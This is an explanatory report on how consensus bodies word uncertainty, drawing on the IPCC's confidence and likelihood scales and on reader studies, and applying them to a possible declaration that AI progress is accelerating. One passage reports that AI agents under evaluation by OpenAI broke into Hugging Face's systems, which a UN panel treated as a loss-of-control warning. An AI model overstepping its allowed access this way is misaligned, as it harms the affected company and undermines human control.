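# Calibrated confidence language in consensus declarations, from the IPCC to AI safety reports

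## What a consensus declaration says and why its wording matters

A consensus assessment is a document in which a group of experts, usually convened by a government or an international organisation, reviews the evidence on a public question and states what its members can agree on. The best-known series comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The IPCC grew out of two meetings at Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, where scientists discussed signs that the climate was warming and that human activity was part of the cause. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". This named a cause, but cautiously, since "suggests" is weaker than "shows" and "discernible" leaves the size of the influence open.

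Experts can reach this kind of agreement without knowing the answer. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, says that a consensus on AI could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows. Without even that agreement, policymakers fear both doing too little and doing too much.

### Assessing and declaring

An assessment informs its readers and leaves them to decide what to do next. A declaration also states publicly that a certain condition holds, and the body that issues it expects others to act on it, for example by releasing money or stopping a project. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes a declaration when it announces an international health emergency.

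The United Nations' panel on AI publishes assessments that no government is obliged to act on. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. A shorter brief followed in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) found that stopping this one incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

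The panel also said that policymakers need scientific evidence that may become clear only after the chance to act has passed. This makes an early declaration tempting, but a body that issues one has to tell the public how uncertain it is.

Any body that speaks for many experts must settle how to word its certainty and who has to approve the wording. Governments go through the IPCC's summaries line by line. At the WHO, one official decides after hearing a committee's advice. A company can also have a say over an outside evaluator's text. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

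A news summary of METR's main finding shows why the wording matters. The consultant Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff on the study thought it likely that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were gaining capability at about double the earlier pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News, in the summary line of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting "most", "likely", the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range.

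In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public sentence would have concluded that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold, while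 the private text supported only the weaker claim that the company could not be sure whether it had.

### Words for certainty

In the IPCC's usage, *likelihood* is the probability that an outcome occurs or that a quantity lies in a range. A panel of engineers inspecting a dam might write, "the dam will very likely hold through the winter". *Confidence* is a qualitative judgement of how well founded a finding is, given the evidence and how far it agrees. The same panel might write, "we have low confidence in that estimate, because only two surveys exist and they conflict". Confidence is not a probability. For example, a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

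A *categorical finding*, such as "the dam is unsafe", states that something is or is not so, or that it belongs to a named class, without giving a probability. It still involves uncertainty. Engineers who call a dam unsafe have decided how large a chance of collapse counts as unsafe and how sure they need to be before saying so, but the people living downstream see only the finding.

"Calibrated" has two senses. *Calibrated language* means words for certainty whose meaning a body has fixed in advance. For example, "very likely" means a probability of 90 to 100% on the scale that the IPCC defines for all its authors. *Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain.

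A body can use confidence terms as defined without being well calibrated. A panel might apply "very likely" to twenty forecasts exactly as its rulebook defines it and then see only ten come true. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A body that makes one declaration about AI will have no such record, but it can at least define its terms.

### Three claims inside "AI is accelerating"

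AI acceleration is a rise in the rate of AI progress, in particular one that AI causes by doing AI research. On a graph of some capability index against time, steady progress is a straight line, however steep, and acceleration is an upward bend. A single jump from one model to the next is not a lasting change of pace if the line then resumes its old slope. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was such a jump at the model called Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the results from the company's internal models rule out that interpretation.

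People who say that AI is accelerating may mean that capabilities are rising faster, that AI is causing the rise, or that the rise will continue. Each claim needs its own evidence. The IPCC's 1995 sentence, for comparison, was about the cause of climate change and contained no forecast.

Anthropic's policy sets a two-part threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already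 crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had written in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The public evidence fits more than one explanation for the faster improvement. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's study by comparing two companies. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the increase. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled about a year later, and nostalgebraist suggests that the same training method may have reached Anthropic late.

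Cotra reports that METR thinks the pace may have first picked up for a mix of reasons, but that AI automation is probably the large majority of why it remains high. Anthropic redacted the grounds for that judgement. METR saw far more information than nostalgebraist did, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can read nostalgebraist's full objection and only the conclusion of METR's reply.

It is harder still to judge whether the rise will continue. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the gains compound, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Her model also includes constraints that slow this process. Capability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used for training, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone means finding improvements perhaps two to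 three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and experiments, which need computing power too. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

Easy discoveries then run out sooner, which pushes her estimate for today to about ten, with wide uncertainty. By this reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after each company's bend, though the data are sparse and noisy. In the first months, a lasting one-off doubling looks much like the start of a runaway process, but the two call for very different responses.

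### Why the signs are ambiguous

The tests keep changing, and whether AI capabilities appear to be accelerating depends on which test one trusts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, which was built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. That test allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not concentrated on work under such constraints. If so, the other measures may partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

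A measure can also miss progress. OpenAI has published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that these figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A panel relying on this measure alone would have reported almost no progress.

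Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The series has 13 models, and its steep part covers less than a year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has raised the possibility that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. Another pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the faster fall, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with spare computing power available. gw doesn't insist that this is true but considers it the hypothesis to beat. There are too few points to tell from the curve alone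 whether that explanation is right or AI did the work.

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could decide it. They rarely share such data, as Anthropic's chief science officer acknowledged when he published the company's loss curve (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. But access would not have settled everything. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

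### Who could issue such a declaration

Several governments came close to creating a body with this task in 2026. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress, none of which has become law, that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

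The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel send regulators a formal alert about a particular model, but not about the pace of the whole field. A California bill would go furthest. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs may use for AI that improves itself, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Someone would then have to decide officially how fast the labs were moving, but legislators have only introduced the bill. None of these arrangements plainly includes a power to declare that AI progress is accelerating, so the declaring body discussed here is hypothetical, although the newer offices could yet acquire that power.

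Existing institutions offer the nearest guide to how a consensus declaration should be worded. The IPCC comes first because it has a defined vocabulary for certainty and its reports need government approval, and because experiments have tested how readers understand its terms. Intelligence agencies also put probabilities into words, but they cannot publish their evidence. The WHO's experience shows what happens when an institution issues a yes-or-no finding that others must act on. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports cover AI, but in ordinary prose. The risk ratings of AI companies and their evaluators come closest to a ruling on acceleration itself.

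## The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales

The IPCC divides its authors into three working groups. The first assesses the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts and how people can adapt, and the third how to cut emissions. A modeller in the first group can run a simulation hundreds of times and count the outcomes, while an author in the third may have only a few case studies on whether a tax changed behaviour. The IPCC wanted one vocabulary for certainty that both could use.

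Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment Report, and warned that such guidelines "will never truly be completed". For the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) issued a four-page note with two numerical scales. The likelihood scale assigned percentages to outcomes, and the confidence scale gave the odds that a statement was correct. "High confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10 and "medium confidence" about 5 in 10, so a medium-confidence finding was about as likely to be wrong as right. In the 2007 report, the first working group mostly used likelihood, the second used both scales, and the third used neither and graded only the evidence and how far experts agreed.

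In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and made six recommendations on uncertainty. The IPCC lists them with its responses in *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. The reviewers wanted all three working groups to rate their understanding in the same qualitative terms and explain how they reached each rating. They also wanted the IPCC to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and to stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to vague outcomes. The IPCC accepted these points and removed the numbers from the confidence scale.

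The IPCC went less far on the other two recommendations. The reviewers asked for numbers alongside the likelihood words, but the IPCC promised only to display the definitions more often. The reviewers also asked for formal elicitation (structured questioning of experts to obtain their probabilities) where practical, and the IPCC encouraged authors to use it "when appropriate".

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote the new rules, a four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The IPCC left them unchanged for its sixth report to keep the two reports consistent. They also appear to apply to the seventh, whose cycle began in 2023. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February workshop, still cites the 2010 note as the guidance that authors follow, though the IPCC has not formally endorsed the briefing.

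Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026) that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. To supplement the note, they recommend basing these statements on systematic reviews, at least where the evidence concerns the effects of past policies.

### Grading evidence and agreement

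Authors start with a draft finding and assess the type (theory, observations, models or expert judgement), amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for it. They then rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research produce consistent results.

Next they grade agreement across the scientific community as "low", "medium" or "high". A dozen authors who all favour one explanation therefore cannot claim high agreement if half their field rejects it. Consistent evidence does not guarantee agreement either. Twenty studies may reach the same result because they all used the same poor dataset, and other experts may then discount them.

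The two grades place the finding in one of nine cells. The table shows what Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to report in each.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades |
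| **Low agreement** | The two grades only | No explicit rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades |

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". It generally rises towards the top right of the grid, but no formula converts a cell into a level, and two teams could assign different levels to findings in the same cell. Authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and explain why they are presenting such findings. They must also write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that sets out the evidence and judgements behind the level they assign.

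When one finding depends on another, authors can grade the two separately. A team may be very sure that a two-metre rise in sea level would flood a certain port but quite unsure that the sea will rise that far. Similarly, a panel on AI could have high confidence that capabilities are improving faster than before but low confidence that AI's own contribution to research is the reason.

### When a finding may carry a probability

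Six criteria, lettered A to F, determine whether authors may go on to state a probability. They run from the least to the most that authors might know about a quantity:

- **A.** The quantity could go either way, or researchers barely understand what drives it. Authors report the grades for evidence and agreement and assign no confidence level.
- **B.** Authors know the direction of change but have little idea of its size. They assign a confidence level if they can.
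- **C.** Authors know the order of magnitude. Again they assign a confidence level if they can.
- **D.** Authors can give a range. They attach a likelihood or probability to it if possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
- **E.** Authors can determine the probability of an event or of a range of outcomes. They use a likelihood term.
- **F.** Authors have a full probability distribution. They show it as a graph or give its percentiles.

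Under E and F, confidence should be high or very high, and authors don't have to state it. In an IPCC report, "likely" without a confidence level therefore implies that the evidence behind the probability is good.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
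| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*\* Additional terms that authors may use when appropriate.*

The ranges overlap because most of the terms set only a minimum or a maximum. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so everything that is very likely is also likely. If each range stopped where the next one began, authors who wrote "likely" would also be asserting that the probability was below 90%, and they might have no evidence for that. But ordinary readers expect a speaker to use the strongest word that fits, so they may well take "likely" to mean "likely, but not very likely", which the IPCC's definition does not imply.

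Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries between likelihood categories are "fuzzy", and that authors with enough information should give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of a likelihood term.

"About as likely as not" is the term most open to misuse. It means a probability between 33% and 66%, and authors need evidence to use it. Someone who has tossed a coin many times has that evidence for heads, but someone who has never seen the coin, and suspects that it may have two heads, does not. Authors who lack the evidence are supposed to report the grades instead, for example "limited evidence, low agreement". The distinction matters because a government told that the chance of some disaster is around one half has good reason to prepare for it, whereas one told that nobody knows might pay for more research first. An AI panel that could not tell whether AI was driving the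 faster progress would have to say so rather than choose the middle of the scale.

At the other extreme, authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when evidence and understanding are "overwhelming". The best-known case predates the 2010 note. In 2007 the IPCC called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal", a word that governments argued over when they approved the summary. But in the same summary it wrote that human greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. The note contains no test for "overwhelming", and one IPCC author has asked where the boundary is between established fact and very high confidence.

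### Writing judgements down first

All these grades come out of group discussion. Groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it and then become overconfident in it. They also stay too close to figures from earlier reports. The 2005 note already warned authors about both problems, but only advised them to notice when people were changing their minds and to allow time to review the changes.

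Mastrandrea and colleagues added a remedy, which is for each team member to write down their own assessment of the uncertainty before the discussion starts. Otherwise the group may never properly discuss some important views, and its final range may be too narrow. The written record also shows how far apart the experts were at the start, which a single agreed grade conceals. But the note presents this only as "one possible way" to avoid the problem, so a team can follow the guidance without doing it.

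### A worked example: climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. The philosophy paper *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes how the IPCC arrived at its 2021 estimate of it.

Earlier reports had relied mainly on climate models. In 2021 the authors had several lines of evidence:

- the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming
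- the temperatures that instruments have recorded
- traces of ancient climates
- "emergent constraints", which use something observable today to narrow down what models project

Each line of evidence has its own weaknesses. The instrumental record is short, and the effect of air pollution on it is uncertain. Reconstructions of ancient climates are imprecise about both the temperatures and what caused them. Because these weaknesses differ, a single mistake is unlikely to have biased every line. A team following the note could reasonably grade the evidence as robust and the agreement as high, which puts the finding in the top right cell.

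The authors could also give a range, so criterion D let them attach a likelihood to it. Their best estimate was 3°C. They judged it "likely" (at least a 66% chance) that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4°C, and "very likely" (at least 90%) that it lies between 2 and 5°C. They had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit, so someone planning for bad outcomes should trust it less than the 2°C limit.

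The authors combined the lines of evidence into these ranges by judgement, not by formula. They borrowed some principles from Bayesian statistics, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in. For example, when two independent lines each made a value below 2°C improbable, the authors treated it as more improbable than either line alone implied.

### What confidence in a probability means

The previous report, in 2013, shows how the two scales together can give two answers to the same question. It described climate sensitivity as likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and as very unlikely to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence. The first statement leaves at most about a third of the probability for all values outside 1.5 to 4.5°C, so it implies, presumably also with high confidence, that a value above 6°C is "unlikely". The IPCC's confidence about values above 6°C was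 therefore either high or medium, depending on whether they are described as "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed attaching confidence to the probability statement rather than to the outcome. The IPCC could then say, without contradiction, that the chance of exceeding 6°C is below 10% with medium confidence and below 33% with high confidence. The wider range is a safer claim, so the same evidence supports it more strongly.

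To make this exact, they start with a collection of probability curves, each of which spreads the probability differently over the possible values. The experts sort the curves into tiers by plausibility. In one example, medium confidence covers only the top tier, and high confidence covers the top two. To grade a claim at a given confidence level, the experts find the lowest and highest probabilities that the curves in those tiers give it. The example has two curves in the top tier. One puts almost no probability above 6°C and the other puts just under 10% there, so the experts report "very unlikely" with medium confidence. Adding the second tier's three curves can widen the range of probabilities but never narrow it.

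*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* replies that the scheme would be coherent if the curves were rival descriptions of a real chance, like the unknown bias of a coin. But such a scheme would not suit climate science, where the curves mostly express incomplete knowledge rather than physical randomness.

Alternatively, the curves might express the experts' degrees of belief. Each curve then has to take account of all the evidence, and experts seldom have even one that does. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues published one of the first for climate sensitivity, which researchers have studied far more closely than, say, monsoon rainfall. Nobody has a principled method for ranking such curves either. Curves from published studies don't solve the problem, because each study uses only part of the evidence, so its curve represents nobody's overall belief.

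This seems a good reason not to adopt the full scheme now. But without it, the two answers about 6°C remain unreconciled, and the paper proposes no alternative. Authors could probably still use the simpler part of the idea, which needs no curves. They would state the probability range their confidence applies to, and widen that range when they want to be more confident. In 2017, Mach and colleagues made a more drastic proposal, to abolish the confidence scale.

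The likelihood scale is also ambiguous. Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC's likelihoods are neither all frequencies, as in classical statistics, nor all degrees of belief. Two findings marked "very likely" may therefore express different kinds of probability.

### How authors use the scales

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 online survey of experts working on the IPCC's sixth cycle of reports. Of the 346 people who opened the survey, many skipped questions. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 69% of earth scientists and about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered that question, so 13 people make up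 the 81%.

Survey respondents then chose a confidence level for each of seven of the grid's nine cells, or declined to give one. Under the note, authors should not assign a confidence level when evidence is limited and agreement is low, but only 12% of respondents declined in that case.

The experts did no better with the likelihood terms. They saw combinations such as "likely" with "medium confidence", both in isolation and in sentences from IPCC reports, and wrote down the range of probabilities they thought each meant. Any answer within the official range counted as accurate, even if it was much narrower.

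| Combination | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The IPCC defines "likely" as 66–100% at every confidence level, so the confidence level should not have affected the experts' answers. But when the experts saw "medium confidence", they moved both ends of their range towards 50%. They were merging the two scales into one, as a reader who had never seen the definitions might. Among the 111 experts who named a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight answers right.

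Some of these people were probably new to the IPCC and had not yet graded a finding, so experienced authors might do better. The result still counts against the idea that a body can fix the meaning of words by publishing a table. If contributors to the reports misread the terms this often, the public is unlikely to do better, and the experiments on lay readers support this.

Interviews by Janzwood, which Kause and colleagues cite, help explain the confusion. Some IPCC authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance. One expert surveyed by Kause and colleagues refused to use either scale and reported only evidence and agreement, saying the two could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

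The finished reports also use the scales unevenly. In the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contains 71% of the likelihood terms found in the chapters, and 42% of the report's authors from the physical science group worked on it. Two more special reports followed in 2019, on land and on the oceans and ice. Confidence terms made up 79%, 94% and 98.5% of the graded terms in the three reports' summaries for policymakers. The summaries also use such terms more often than before, with about 11 per page in the 2019 reports compared with an average of 4.3 in 2007.

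Low-confidence statements are fairly common in the chapters of the special reports, but the summaries contain almost none of them and almost never give separate grades for evidence and agreement. The authors left these out because space was short and they expected governments to ask why a summary should mention something the authors barely knew. As a result, someone who reads only the summary will think the science is more settled than the chapters show.

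### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

Leaving out what is hard to grade can do harm when the omitted part is also the most dangerous. By 2007 scientists had seen some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speed up. Faster ice flow into the sea can raise sea level much further than melting alone, but the models of the time could not simulate this properly. The IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s across its emissions scenarios, but those figures excluded rapid changes in ice flow.

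The report disclosed the exclusion and stated that the upper figures would increase by 10 to 20 centimetres if the faster ice flow grew in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be ruled out. But the numbers were easier to quote than the caveat. An engineer who took 59 centimetres as the worst case for a sea wall would have ignored the process most likely to push sea level rise above that figure.

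The guidance at the time did not require this choice. The 2005 note advised authors to pay attention to outcomes with serious consequences, and it allowed them to report the direction of a change without its size. But a table of numerical ranges could not include a contribution that nobody could quantify.

Mastrandrea and colleagues were more explicit in 2010, encouraging authors to describe the extremes of a distribution, in words if they had no numbers. They also pointed out that framing a finding to avoid false alarms, or to avoid missing a real danger, affects which information authors emphasise. The 2007 range was framed to avoid false alarms.

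In 2021 the IPCC treated the same risk differently. Alongside its likely range for sea level, it wrote that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, and it marked this statement "low confidence". The 2010 note reserves the low grades for statements of this kind. A panel on AI would face a similar decision about a runaway acceleration in AI progress, which has no past record from which to estimate a probability. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel could include that possibility as a low-confidence finding and give its reasons, even without a probability.

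## How readers understand probability words

A body can define "very likely" however it chooses, but its readers already have their own idea of what the phrase means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that each person tends to interpret such a phrase consistently, though some studies dispute this, and that interpretations vary widely between people. One reader may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

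The experiments suggest that these differences often don't average out to the intended meaning, even for a body with millions of readers. Readers also use the words to infer things that the definitions don't cover, such as how bad the event would be and whether scientists agree about it.

### Severity

The IPCC first used a defined likelihood scale throughout a report in 2001. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, tested the scale on 152 science undergraduates at Boston University. Half played a television weather forecaster who knew that an event had a 10% chance and chose one of the IPCC's seven terms to describe that chance. The other half played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose one of the IPCC's seven probability ranges. For some students in each half, the event was a powerful hurricane striking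 near Boston, and for the others it was a few early snow flurries.

The forecasters tended to use stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, although the two were equally likely. The viewers adjusted in the opposite direction, most often choosing 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. In ordinary conversation these two habits cancel out, because speakers exaggerate the chance of a disaster and listeners discount the exaggeration, ending up near the right number. IPCC authors can't exaggerate, because their scale requires the same word for every event of the same probability, so readers who discount anyway will underestimate the worst outcomes.

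Patt and Schrag use invented figures to illustrate the cost of misjudging probabilities. A hurricane that would do $10 million of damage and has a 10% chance of arriving carries an expected loss of $1 million, but readers who take the chance to be 5% will prepare for only $500,000. Snow flurries that would do $10,000 of damage and have the same 10% chance carry an expected loss of $1,000, and readers who take the chance to be 15% will prepare for $1,500. The extra $500 of preparation for flurries is far too small to offset the $500,000 shortfall for the hurricane.

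Readers may not always discount severe events. The students may have thought that hurricanes near Boston are rarer than September snow, and people assign a lower number to a phrase when they think the event is rare. Patt and Schrag describe a 1990 experiment by Weber and Hilton that tried to separate the effects of severity and rarity by telling people that several illnesses were equally common. People assigned higher probabilities to a doctor's words when the illness was more serious, but the probabilities fell again when it was life-threatening. Severity seems to change how people read probability words, but a body warning of a catastrophe can't be sure whether it will raise or lower readers' estimates.

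### Readings closer to 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. After each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind.

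There were four conditions:

- The first group had no guidance.
- The second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time.
- The third saw the IPCC's range next to the term in every sentence.
- The fourth saw a narrower range that lay within the IPCC's.

Only 3.1% of readers without guidance and 6.0% of those with the table gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above the IPCC's minimum of 90%. This test is strict because it excludes answers such as 85–95%, and about two thirds of each group gave ranges that crossed 90%. But 32% of readers without guidance and 27% of those with the table gave ranges entirely below 90%. A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%.

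In this pattern, called *regressive interpretation*, readers take a probability word to mean something closer to 50% than the writer intended. The middle column below combines the first two groups, and the last column combines the two groups that saw numbers in the sentences.

| Term | IPCC definition | Median best estimate, words only | Median best estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
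| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When readers saw only the words, their median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Double negatives in the test may have contributed to this result, but they probably explain little of it, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. They had rewritten four sentences to get enough negative terms, and three of these became double negatives. One called it "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and a reader who loses track of the negatives will give a high number.

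Printing numbers in the sentences reduced the share of readers' best estimates that fell outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%, and the share of readers who put at least two of the terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. When the printed ranges were narrower than the official ones, 39% of readers' own ranges lay entirely within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 22% when readers saw the full official ranges.

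In 2014 Budescu and three co-authors published a much larger study, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the total as almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, with one group able to consult the table and the other shown the numbers beside each term. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

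The numbers helped in every language and made the meanings of the terms more similar across languages. This is useful to an international body because a translator has to find an equivalent for "likely" but can copy "66%" unchanged. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) reported in *Verbal probabilities* that average agreement with the IPCC's definitions rose from 27% to 40%. Participants with a link to the table opened it only about one time in eight.

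Even when they could see the numbers, readers gave more answers outside the IPCC's ranges than inside. Some may have reported what they believed about the climate instead of what the authors meant. The IPCC's overlapping ranges may also have confused people, as Wintle and colleagues suggest, since "likely (>66%)" doesn't show where the range ends.

### Where the numbers appear

Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with terms from US intelligence reports, whose official ranges do not overlap. "Likely", for example, means 55–80%. The 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them from Australia. Each read eight statements in one of four formats: with no numbers, with a link to the table of definitions, with a pop-up that appeared on hovering over the term, or with the range in brackets after the term.

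The researchers scored each answer by how much the reader's range overlapped the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. A reader who answers 1–15% shares 10 percentage points with that range, and the two ranges together span 19, so the score is 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) objected in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* that this score penalizes narrow interpretations. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. They rescored the data using the share of each reader's range that lay inside the official one.

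| Format | Overlap, original score | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin's score | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Agreement is much higher on the new score, but brackets still produce much more agreement than the table. The table failed largely because people didn't look at it. Just under half of those who had the link opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements on average. The IPCC prints its definitions in a table or footnote, so its readers are in much the same position.

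People who see "likely (55–80%)" can copy the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that they would remember the range a week later or use it well. Printing the range does at least give readers the right numbers, which most of those who saw only the word had no way of knowing.

### Whether the method produces the effect

Some of the regressive pattern could come from the way researchers collect answers. Because a slider stops at 100%, someone who understands "very likely" as 95% but moves the slider carelessly can answer at most 5 points too high or 95 points too low. Careless answers therefore pull the average towards the middle even if everybody understands the phrase.

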